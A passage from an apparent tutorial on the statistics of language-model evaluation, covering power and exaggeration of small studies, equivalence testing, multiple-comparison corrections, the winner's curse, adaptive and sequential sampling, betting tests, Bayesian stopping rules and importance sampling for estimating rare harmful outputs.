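His example has 198 questions, a within-prompt variance of 1/6 for each model, and a between-prompt variance of 1/9 for the difference. Collecting ten answers per question from each model instead of one cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The 1/9 comes from his arithmetic slip about paired variance, and the correct value is 1/12. With that value, the minimum falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, and no number of repeats can bring it below 5.7. If more questions were available, the same 3,960 answers could cover 1,980 questions, with one answer per question from each model, and the minimum would be 4.1 points.

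Miller's advice that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions comes from a similar example, in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. The corrected figure is 727. But the example assumes zero within-prompt variance, as if the evaluator could read the exact probability of each answer. If each model answers each question once, detecting the same gap takes about 3,600 questions.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

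Suppose the true gap is 4 points and the models share 100 prompts and disagree on 12 percent of them. The standard error is 3.4 points, so an estimate has to reach 6.7 points to be significant. The study gets there about one time in five. Every significant result it can produce overstates the gap, and the average one is more than double the truth:

| True gap (points) | Power | Smallest significant gap | Average significant gap | Exaggeration |
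|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 6.8 | 8.3 | 4.2 times |
| 4 | 21% | 6.7 | 8.7 | 2.2 times |
| 8 | 66% | 6.6 | 9.9 | 1.2 times |

The 8 points observed between models A and B are therefore about what a 4-point gap looks like when it happens to reach significance.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls a significant result that exaggerates the effect a Type M (magnitude) error, and one in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. At 80 percent power, significant results overstate the effect by only 12 percent on average, and almost none have the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50 percent power, and wrong signs below about 10 percent.

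Their main example has nearly the same numbers as models A and B. A 2007 study found that the most attractive parents in a survey had 56 percent girls among their first children, against 48 percent for other parents, a gap of 8 points with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on births suggests that any true difference would be well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a study of this size would have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time and overstate the effect eightfold on average.

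Outside knowledge makes that result implausible, and Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed effect also come from outside knowledge. An evaluator comparing two releases of one model, whose past releases have differed by a point or two, should doubt an 8-point gap more than someone comparing models from different developers. Putting the observed gap into the power formula adds no information, since a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives 50 percent power. The observed gap is also a poor basis for planning a follow-up. If the true gap is 4 points, the 140 prompts that would suffice for 8 points give only about 28 percent power.

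Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, objects that Gelman later described these calculations as having mainly "rhetorical value" and not as a method he would use in practice, although the 2014 article recommends them before and after data collection. The objection is about how often to report such numbers and doesn't affect the arithmetic behind the table. A confidence interval beside the estimate gives much of the same warning.

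Language researchers have long published underpowered comparisons. Card and colleagues examined claims of improvement on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. On one test with 1,725 questions, they estimated the minimum detectable effect at 1.62 points, while papers claiming a new record reported an average gain of 0.63 points. They estimated that only 46 percent of the published improvements they collected had adequate power.

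### When the test finds nothing

Suppose a third model, C, refuses 16 of the 100 prompts. It refuses eight that A answers and answers four that A refuses. C's refusal rate is 4 points higher than A's, with a 95 percent interval from −2.7 to 10.7, so the difference is not significant. The data are consistent with C refusing as often as A, but also with C refusing nearly twice as often. A small enough evaluation will find no significant difference between almost any two models, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that an update left behaviour unchanged.

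Such a claim needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first declares a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice, and then tries to rule out gaps beyond it. The standard method is called TOST, for two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, models A and C give:

1. Test whether the true gap could be −5 points or lower. The estimate lies 9 points above that, or 2.6 standard errors. This exceeds the one-sided limit of 1.645, so the test rules it out.
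2. Test whether the true gap could be +5 points or higher. The estimate lies only 1 point below that, or 0.3 standard errors, so the test cannot rule it out.

Both tests must succeed to show equivalence, so the evaluator cannot call A and C equivalent. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval, here −1.7 to 9.7, lies entirely within the margin.

Proving equivalence takes more data than many evaluators expect. If the true gap is zero and the models disagree on a share d of the prompts, 80 percent power at a margin m requires

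n = 8.56 × d / m²

With 12 percent disagreement and a true gap of zero, a 5-point margin requires 412 prompts and a 2-point margin requires about 2,570. With only 100 prompts, the margin would have to be about 10 points. If the true gap is 2 points, the 5-point margin requires about 820 prompts.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) publishes tables of these sample sizes for models stored at lower numerical precision to save memory. Its formula uses 6.18 instead of 8.56 because it accounts for the estimate straying too far in only one direction. When the true gap is zero, the estimate can fall outside the margin on either side, so Singh's sample sizes give 60 percent power instead of the stated 80. For MMLU at a margin of 2 points, the table lists 2,164 questions, but the correct number is about 3,000.

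In the same paper, Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matches its original, and this audit does not depend on that formula. None of the claims had a margin declared in advance, and none came with the item-by-item results for the tasks in question, which readers would need to run the test themselves.

An equivalence test on two rates also doesn't show whether the models behave the same way on individual prompts. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons of a compressed model with its original. In 145 of them the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Similarly, two models could each refuse 12 of 100 prompts and have no refused prompt in common.

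The conclusion of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points and found all 12 models it tested equivalent in the two languages. For four of them, McNemar's test also found a significant difference of up to 4.8 points. Both findings can be true because a real difference can fall inside the margin, but a reader who cares about 4 points can't rely on the equivalence result to rule out a difference of that size. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets its margin at 5 points and repeats the test at 3 and 7, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

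Few studies of model behaviour have enough data to show that an effect is within a narrow margin of zero. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which studies models that give in to a user's pushback, had 28 and 39 items for two apparent null effects, so it could bound them only within 9.0 and 11.4 points. With 196 items, it confirmed one null effect to within 4.5 points.

### The cost of many comparisons

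An evaluator might test, at the 5 percent level, whether each of 15 personas changes a model's refusal rate. If no persona has any effect, the expected number of false alarms is 0.75, whether or not the tests are independent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 percent. Comparing every persona with every other would take 105 tests and produce about five false alarms on average.

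Tests that use the same data are correlated, which lowers the chance of at least one false alarm. Comparing every pair of four equally good models takes six tests, and if these were independent, that chance would be 26 percent at the 5 percent significance level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found about 19 percent in simulations.

With the Bonferroni correction, each of the 15 persona tests needs a p-value below 0.0033 to count as significant. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, however the tests are related. It also lowers power, because an estimate must now lie at least 2.94 standard errors from zero. Detecting the 8-point gap with 80 percent power takes 254 shared prompts instead of 140. With 100 prompts, the power falls from 66 to 29 percent.

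Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. This rate is the expected share of false alarms among the results that the evaluator declares significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, keeps it below a chosen level such as 5 percent:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k the limit 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and declare that result and all those ranked before it significant.

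Suppose eight of the 15 persona tests have p-values below 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.019 | 0.0033 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.030 | 0.0033 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.041 | 0.0033 | 0.0267 |

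Bonferroni keeps two results and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps six. Bonferroni, or Holm's slightly more powerful version, suits a claim that would do serious harm if wrong, such as an accusation that a model treats a particular group unfairly. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first search for personas to study further.

The 5 percent in the second method is an average over many studies. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) treats it as a guarantee on the expected number of false discoveries in a list of a given length, which is stronger than the guarantee the procedure gives. The procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a stricter variant, the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, works under any dependence. This matters when comparing all pairs of models, because a lucky score for one model widens its lead over a weaker model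 and narrows its deficit to a stronger one, which can make the tests negatively related.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applied Bonferroni to a search for input features that shift models' decisions, testing 30 to 190 features per model on up to 2,500 pairs of inputs. The 52 biases it reports average 3.4 points, but 17 have 95 percent intervals that include zero. This is probably because the power analysis uses McNemar's paired test, while the Agresti-Caffo intervals treat the two sets of answers as independent.

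Corrections for multiple comparisons cover only the tests that the evaluator counts. Two definitions of refusal, two judges and two temperatures give eight versions of the same comparison, and an evaluator who looks at all eight and reports the clearest result has run eight tests. Checking the result repeatedly while data come in has a similar effect. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends fixing the metrics and cutoffs before the run and reporting every configuration, including unfavourable ones.

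### Reporting the best of several

Suppose an evaluator tries ten system prompts to reduce a model's false refusals, but none has any effect and the true rate stays at 12 percent. If the evaluator tests each one on a separate set of 100 test prompts, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 7 percent. The best result is partly due to luck, so it overstates how well that system prompt works. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The same mechanism inflates significant results in small studies, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* points out that correcting for multiple comparisons does not remove it. Testing all ten on the same 100 prompts reduces the bias, because they then share much of the luck.

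Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated the problem with candidates that all had a true score of 59.6 percent on a 500-question test. One developer reported the best of several candidates, and a rival always reported the best of three:

| Candidates tried | Inflation of the best score (points) | How often the developer beat the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48% |
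| 5 | 2.3 | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94% |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, but the ranking soon depends almost entirely on who searched more.

Their remedy, SIREN, starts after the search has ended:

1. Freeze the list of candidate prompts and take a set of questions that the search did not use.
2. Split these questions at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
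3. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for better candidates.
4. Average the candidates' scores on the second half using those weights.
5. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.
6. Compute an interval by giving each question a random multiplier, which applies to everything that question contributed across all the splits.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using eleven open-weight models, two prompt-search methods and four search budgets, for 176 cases in all. The winner's score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.2 points of it. The winner's score matched the reference on whether the tuned prompt beat the default one in 109 cases, and SIREN's estimate matched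 it in 167.

This comparison favours SIREN because the reference is the score of SIREN's own weighted rule. With the settings used, the weights barely distinguish between candidates. Two prompts with accuracies of 40 and 30 percent get weights of 52.5 and 47.5 percent. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole list, but most developers would deploy the winner. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the mean errors were 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and each got the direction right in 165 of the 176 cases. In these experiments, most of the apparent optimism came from comparing two different deployment rules. The simulation is better evidence for the winner's curse, and it shows that the curse is a danger when the test is small and the candidates are nearly equal.

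An evaluator who plans to deploy one prompt can avoid the bias more simply by choosing the winner on one set of test prompts and reporting its rate on a new set. Rerunning the winner on the original set removes the bias from lucky answers, but not the bias from test prompts that happened to suit it. The evaluator needs to run only the winner and the default prompt on the second set, so that set can be much larger than the first.

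## Choosing the next sample and stopping early

The designs so far fix the number of prompts and answers before the run starts. An evaluator can instead use the labels as they arrive to decide which prompt to send next and when to stop. Both can save many model calls, but ordinary tests and intervals assume that the results did not influence the sample size.

### Sampling the least certain prompt

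Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many prompts on a list a model refuses more often than some threshold, such as half the time. A few answers settle this for a prompt that the model always refuses, and further answers to it are mostly wasted. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, treat the choice of the next prompt as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. Each prompt is a machine, each answer is a pull, and the payoff is the drop in uncertainty about the count. The method works as follows:

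1. Give every prompt its own Beta posterior for its per-prompt probability.
2. Compute γ, the posterior probability that the prompt lies below the threshold. The prompt adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count, which is 0 when its side is certain and at most 0.25.
3. Work out what γ(1 − γ) would become after one more refusal and after one more answer of another kind. Average the two, weighting each by its probability, and subtract the result from the current value. This is the expected drop.
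4. Send the prompt with the largest expected drop, label the answer, update that prompt's posterior and repeat.

With a threshold of one half and uniform priors, γ is 0.016 for a prompt the model has refused five times out of five, and one more answer would lower the variance by 0.0004 on average. For a prompt it has refused three times out of five, γ is 0.34 and the expected drop is 0.018, about 50 times as large.

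Step 3 needs a value for the probability of a refusal. The greedy rule uses the mean of the prompt's posterior. Thompson sampling draws a random value from the posterior instead, so it sometimes tries prompts that the greedy rule would skip.

Kher and colleagues compared the greedy rule and Thompson sampling with a round-robin, which sends every prompt equally often. They averaged over 1,000 runs and measured the error against the posterior from all the answers they had collected. On two agent benchmarks, the household tasks of ALFWorld and the web-search questions of GAIA, the greedy rule needed 43 to 44 percent fewer answers on average than the round-robin. On GAIA, it reached an average error of half a question with about 8 answers per question, compared with 14 for the round-robin. On MT-Bench, where they counted the prompts on which a judge reliably preferred one of two models, it needed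 less than half as many answers. Thompson sampling did slightly worse than the greedy rule.

Neither rule gained much on JailbreakBench, where GPT-4o-mini answered 100 harmful prompts and the threshold was a refusal probability of 95 percent. The model refused most of the prompts nearly every time, but with a uniform prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95 percent sure that the probability exceeds this threshold. Almost every prompt therefore stayed uncertain, and the rules spread their answers much as the round-robin did. With a threshold of 80 percent, 13 refusals in a row are enough, so the budget can move to the few prompts still in doubt. At thresholds of 80 percent or lower, the greedy rule saved 54 to 84 percent.

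When adaptive sampling is used to compare two models, choosing prompts separately for each model gives them different mixes of prompts, and part of the measured gap may come from that difference. Kher and colleagues instead add the two models' expected drops for each prompt and give both models the prompt with the largest total. In a simulation with half as many answers per model as there were prompts, this picked the better model in 84 percent of runs, compared with 73 percent for the round-robin.

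### More answers where they vary most

Counting prompts above a threshold is a different task from estimating a benchmark rate. A prompt that the model refuses half the time is quickly settled if the threshold is 95 percent, but it adds the most noise to an average. If prompt i gets nᵢ answers, the variance of the average over N fixed prompts is

(1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ

One more answer to prompt i lowers its variance term by about pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ². A fixed number of answers is best divided so that this reduction is the same for every prompt, which makes nᵢ proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). This is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934.

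In the earlier example, the model never refuses 80 of the 100 prompts, always refuses 10 and refuses the other 10 half the time. With 1,000 answers spread evenly across the prompts, the benchmark refusal rate has a standard error of 0.50 percentage points. An evaluator who knew these probabilities would run each of the 90 consistent prompts once and each of the other ten 91 times, which would reduce the standard error to 0.17 points.

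In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities from a pilot, and a small pilot can make the final estimate less precise. With two pilot answers per prompt, a prompt that the model refuses half the time gets the same label twice in half of all cases. Its estimated variance is then zero, so it gets only the minimum of one further answer. On average, this leaves five of the ten noisy prompts with three answers each, and the standard error rises to about 0.84 points. A longer pilot reduces the problem but leaves fewer answers to allocate. The problem is especially common with rare behaviours, since five pilot answers all agree 59 percent of the time when the true probability is 10 percent.

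Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, measured how much of the possible gain remains when the probabilities must be estimated. They collected 1,024 answers from each of six Qwen models to each of 1,418 problems, then simulated budgets of 8 to 64 answers per problem. Allocating answers with perfect knowledge of the probabilities would have cut the variance by about 60 percent. Neyman allocation based on raw pilot results cut it by 6 to 9 percent, even with the best pilot length chosen in hindsight.

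Their own method assumes that all the problems' probabilities come from one Beta distribution, which it estimates from the whole pilot, so a problem with only passes or only failures still has a positive estimated variance. This cut the final estimate's variance by 12.8 percent at 8 answers per problem and 33.6 percent at 64. To keep the final estimate unbiased, they average the pilot and the later answers with a weight fixed before the run, because a weight that depended on the results could favour lucky ones. Waiting for the pilot to finish takes time, so at 8 answers per problem, running a few more evenly spread answers reached the same precision sooner. At 16 or more, the adaptive plan was faster.

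For a population rate, these gains matter less, because the choice of prompts usually contributes most of the error. Neyman allocation can still help divide new prompts among categories. The rule in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) is to sample category j in proportion to qⱼσⱼ/√cⱼ, where qⱼ is the category's share of the target population, σⱼ is the standard deviation of its scores and cⱼ is the cost of each answer.

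The best split changes if the evaluator wants a separate interval for every category and plans to stop when their weighted sum is narrow enough. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the evaluator minimises a sum of widths instead of a sum of variances. If answers cost the same in every category, the optimal share is then proportional to (qⱼσⱼ)^(2/3). A category that would get eight times as many answers as another under Neyman's rule gets only four times as many. Hait also shows that, with ten equal categories, the combined interval is at least √10, or 3.2, times as wide as one computed from a single pooled sample.

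### How early looks inflate false positives

Suppose two models behave alike, and an evaluator compares them on 500 shared prompts, running an ordinary test at the 5 percent level after every 100. The evaluator stops and reports a difference as soon as a test is significant. Each look gives chance another opportunity. If the five looks were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. They share data, since the second look includes the first 100 prompts and so on, which brings it down to 14 percent. For equally spaced looks, the bell-curve approximation gives:

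| Number of looks | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The false positive rate keeps rising towards 100 percent, so an evaluator who tests after every prompt and never stops sampling will eventually find a "significant" difference between identical models.

One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter limit at each. Pocock's method, from 1977, uses the same limit every time. With five looks, each requires a p-value below 0.016 instead of 0.05, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent. For 80 percent power, the maximum sample must be about 23 percent larger, so the comparison of models A and B that needed 140 shared prompts would need up to 172, though it will often stop well before that.

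Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to recorded results for 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping when a model's score was known to within 2.5 points used a fifth of the 14,400 questions. They also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. When two models were more than 2 points apart, early stopping usually saved at least 60 percent of the questions, but with gaps under 1.2 points the test typically ran through the full set. The sequential test separated 76 percent of the pairs, compared with 55 percent for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. It could use up to twelve times as many questions, though, so this doesn't show that it is more powerful for the same data. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) also notes that close models may need almost the whole benchmark.

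### A test built as a bet

Pocock's limit is valid only for the planned number of looks. A different kind of test, which works like a bet against the hypothesis being tested, stays valid however often the evaluator looks.

Suppose a developer states that a model refuses at most 1 percent of safe requests, and an evaluator suspects that the rate is closer to 5 percent. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after every answer:

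- After a refusal, multiply the stake by 0.05/0.01 = 5.
- After any other answer, multiply it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.
- If the stake ever reaches 20, reject the developer's statement.

Each factor is the label's probability at a 5 percent refusal rate divided by its probability at a 1 percent rate. Three refusals multiply the stake by 125, and it stays above 20 with up to 44 other answers. The test therefore rejects if the third refusal comes within the first 47 answers. It also rejects if the second comes within the first 7, the fourth within the first 87 or the fifth within the first 127.

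The error guarantee follows from the odds. If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, the expected factor for one answer is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1. The bet is therefore fair, and no stopping rule can make it profitable on average. Suppose the evaluator stops as soon as the stake reaches 20, and let r be the probability that this ever happens. The average final stake is then at least 20r. It cannot exceed the starting stake of 1, so r is at most 1/20, or 5 percent. If the true rate is below 1 percent, the expected factor is below 1, so the bet loses money on average and the 5 percent limit still holds.

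This bound is called Ville's inequality. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. A stake that keeps this property whenever the evaluator stops is an e-process. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), a test like this one is the sequential test Abraham Wald published in 1945, without its lower limit for accepting the hypothesis.

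The bet saves the most answers when the behaviour is much more common than the hypothesis allows. If the true rate is 20 percent, the test needs between 10 and 16 answers on average. If it is 5 percent, the test needs between 73 and 112, which saves little because a fixed sample of 110 answers would detect that rate with 80 percent power. The stake tends to shrink when the true rate is below about 2.5 percent, so at 2 percent, twice what the developer stated, the test will probably never reject. An evaluator can set the odds from the answers collected so far instead of fixing them at 5 percent, and the game remains fair as long as the odds for each answer are set before it arrives.

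The same idea gives an interval that is valid at every moment, called a confidence sequence. The evaluator bets against every possible rate at once, and the interval contains the rates against which the stake is still below 20. One version spreads each bet evenly over all the alternative rates. For model A's 12 refusals in 100 prompts, it gives 4.0 to 25.4 percent, while the Wilson interval is 7.0 to 19.8 percent. The confidence sequence is about two thirds wider, but it lets the evaluator stop at any time. Rates estimated after an early stop also tend to be too high. For a model with a true refusal rate of 5 percent, every run in which the test above rejects within 47 answers has an observed rate of at least 6.4 percent.

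### Sequential tests in practice

*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for checking whether an updated agent has got worse, uses Wald's test with both limits. In its example, an agent should pass 90 percent of its trials and the test has to detect a drop to 80 percent. A test with a fixed sample size needs about 109 trials. The paper reports that the sequential test needs 52 trials on average if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. Wald's approximation gives about 54 in both cases, which is about half the fixed sample size, so the paper's figure of 34 looks too optimistic.

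Stopping early can also fail to save queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests whether a service secretly answers some queries with a model other than the one it advertises. A betting test stopped after about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different-sized model from the same family, and after about 68 when it was a distinct model. Both averages are comparable to the fixed budget that the paper computes for the same task. The test's false alarm rate was 0.45 percent, far below the permitted 5 percent. When only the model's temperature changed, the test almost never detected the change within 200 queries.

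Betting tests are most useful when an auditor chooses each case based on earlier results, because a sample chosen this way is a poor guide to average performance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, therefore test a different hypothesis, that the system meets a minimum score on every sizeable subgroup of inputs. If that is true, bets against any subgroup at most break even on average, so the auditor can chase suspicious cases without raising the false alarm rate. They audited a language model that extracts social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and found the failure with fewer annotations than auditing plans fixed in advance.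 Across all their experiments, the best cases needed about 20 observations. An audit that finds no weakness is less conclusive, because a poor auditor can miss one.

Careful prompt selection does not always shorten a sequential evaluation. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used earlier models' results to predict which of 500 questions would be most informative about a new model, and stopped when the confidence sequence was narrow enough. On their synthetic data, no selection rule was always best, and uniform random selection was competitive and sometimes better. One reason is that an evaluator who favours some questions has to give extra weight to answers from the others to avoid bias. A rarely chosen question can then change the stake so much that every bet has to be small.

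### Do Bayesian posteriors need a correction?

Many Bayesian statisticians hold that early stopping needs no correction, a position known as the stopping rule principle. A posterior depends only on the prior and the data, and 12 refusals in 100 answers are the same data whether the evaluator planned to collect 100 answers or stopped there after seeing the result. Kher and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they state that their posteriors remain valid even though earlier answers determine the next prompt.

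*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) builds on the principle with optstop, a software library from the UK AI Security Institute. Optstop stops sampling once a credible interval (97 percent by default) is narrower than a width the evaluator sets, or has nearly stopped shrinking. In nine test evaluations, each planned with about 200 items, ten answers per item and a target width of 5 points, it would have removed 57 to 97 percent of the answers. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average.

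Ten answers per item is a generous plan, and Pilditch expects leaner designs to save fewer answers. Some runs also stopped before reaching the target precision. One pass-or-fail evaluation had a score near 50 percent and at most about 820 answers left after the cut. Even if those answers were independent, the interval would be about 7.6 points wide, which is wider than the target. The run must have ended for another reason, probably because the interval had nearly stopped shrinking.

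The objection to the principle is that checking the results repeatedly raises the false positive rate. With a flat prior and a reasonably large sample, the posterior probability that model B refuses more often than model A is close to one minus the one-sided p-value. An evaluator who looks five times and stops when this probability passes 97.5 percent, or falls below 2.5 percent, is therefore running the ordinary test five times. If the models are identical, the evaluator will report a difference 14 percent of the time.

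A Bayesian can reply with a different calculation. If the true gaps between models vary across many evaluations just as the prior assumes, then among the evaluations that stop with 97.5 percent certainty about which model refuses more, at least 97.5 percent will be right, whatever the stopping rule. Both calculations are correct, but the Bayesian one averages over the gaps in the prior, while the error rate is computed for a fixed gap. The disagreement matters when the prior is wrong. A developer who compares successive releases, most of them nearly identical, with a prior that treats large gaps as common will announce too many differences, and checking the results more often makes this worse.

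The two views agree when both hypotheses are exact rates. The stake in the bet above is then also the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. If the evaluator considers 1 and 5 percent equally likely beforehand, a stake of 20 gives the 5 percent rate a posterior probability of 95 percent, and the false positive guarantee still holds.

The agreement no longer holds when a hypothesis covers a range of rates. If the evaluator replaces "1 percent" with a uniform prior from 0 to 1 percent, the first refusal multiplies the Bayes factor by 10 instead of 5. If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, the expected factor for the first answer is 1.045. Because this is above 1, Ville's inequality no longer limits the error at that rate. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, note that in general a Bayes factor carries the guarantee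 on average over the prior, and that a guarantee for every rate in the range is a stronger requirement. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes the idea that Bayes factors are immune to stopping rules as folklore that holds only under specific conditions.

Stopping when an interval is narrow distorts the result less than stopping when it excludes zero, because the width depends only weakly on which model is ahead. Stopping on width can still end a run too soon when the behaviour is rare, because several answers in a row with no refusals give a narrow interval near zero. Optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated rate is below 1 percent.

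In Pilditch's simulations, 94 percent intervals from the statistical model for yes-or-no scores contained the true value only about 80 percent of the time. Pilditch attributes this to finite samples, not to a flaw in the model. A reader who expects such intervals to contain the true value 94 percent of the time would be misled. An evaluator can check for this before the run by simulating the planned stopping rule at several fixed true rates, which requires no calls to the language model.

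## Importance sampling for rare behaviours

Adaptive sampling and early stopping still draw every answer from the model under test, so they help little with a behaviour that the model almost never shows. Such behaviours can matter because a popular model gives so many answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If one answer in a million were harmful, that would be about 2,500 a day.

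### What plain sampling costs

Dividing the standard error √(p(1 − p)/N) by the rate p gives the relative error, √((1 − p)/(pN)). Setting this to 10 percent and solving for N gives 100(1 − p)/p, or about 100/p when p is small, so the evaluator has to see the behaviour about 100 times, however rare it is.

| True rate | Answers needed for a 10% relative error | Chance that 1,000 answers show no case |
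|---|---|---|
| 12% | 733 | about 0 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 100 million | 99.9% |

Setting an upper limit on the rate of a rare behaviour takes fewer answers than estimating the rate. By the rule of three, if none of 30,000 answers shows the behaviour, its rate is below 0.01 percent with 95 percent confidence, but this result can't distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

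### Sampling from a different model

Importance sampling draws answers from a proposal, a second model that shows the behaviour often, and corrects for the difference between the two models. For a fixed prompt, let P(y) be the probability that the model under test gives answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) leaves the rate unchanged:

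p = Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y)

The second sum is an average over answers drawn from the proposal. The ratio w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) is the answer's weight. The evaluator therefore generates N answers with the proposal and computes

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ)

If the proposal gives some answer 200 times as often as the original model does, each appearance counts as 1/200 of a case. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every answer that shows the behaviour and that the original model can produce. Its variance is the average of the squared terms minus the square of their average:

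variance of p̂ = (1/N) × [Σ P(y)² h(y)/Q(y) − p²]

Using the original model as its own proposal (Q = P) gives the plain Monte Carlo variance, p(1 − p)/N. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best possible proposal gives each answer a probability proportional to P(y)h(y). It would produce only answers that show the behaviour, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal p, so one answer would give the rate exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, so practical methods try to approximate it.

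Suppose the true rate is 0.1 percent and the proposal shows the behaviour 20 percent of the time, having multiplied the probability of every such answer by 200. All the weights that count are then 0.005. About 100 of 500 answers will show the behaviour, and the estimate will be close to 100 × 0.005/500, or 0.1 percent. With constant weights, the relative error depends only on the proposal's own rate r:

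relative error = √((1 − r)/(rN)) = √(0.8/(0.2 × 500)) = 9 percent

Plain sampling with 500 answers has a relative error of 141 percent, and 61 percent of such studies would contain no case of the behaviour. Reaching the 9 percent relative error with plain sampling would take about 125,000 answers, 250 times as many.

Weights are rarely constant. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts, which in the notation used here gives

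relative error² = [(1 − r) + D]/(rN)

D is the variance of the weights among the answers that show the behaviour, divided by the square of their mean. Suppose the behaviour is citing an invented source, and half of the sources the model invents are books and half are court cases. A proposal that invents a book in 10 percent of its answers and a court case in another 10 percent has D = 0. One that invents a book in 18 percent and a court case in 2 percent has the same r, but D is 1.8 and the relative error rises from 9 to 16 percent.

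Importance sampling is harder for long answers, because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the proposal gives every token of a 200-token answer a probability 5 percent lower than the original model does, the weight is (1/0.95)²⁰⁰, or about 28,500.

### Making the proposal from the model itself

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, start from the model under test and make a version of it that misbehaves more often. They use activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity while it writes, in a direction found by comparing its activity on contrasting sets of examples. A stronger shift produces more harmful answers but also moves the proposal further from the original model, so the weights become less even. Two adjustments bring it back:

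- **Mixing.** At each token, the proposal draws from a blend of the steered and the original model. If the original's share is α, no single token can have a ratio above 1/α.
- **Switching.** The proposal writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. The later tokens have the same probability under both, so only the first few affect the weight.

Mixing token by token doesn't usefully limit the weight of a whole answer. With α at one half, the weight of a 20-token answer can still reach about a million. An older form of mixing picks one of the two models at random to write the entire answer, which caps the full weight at 1/α.

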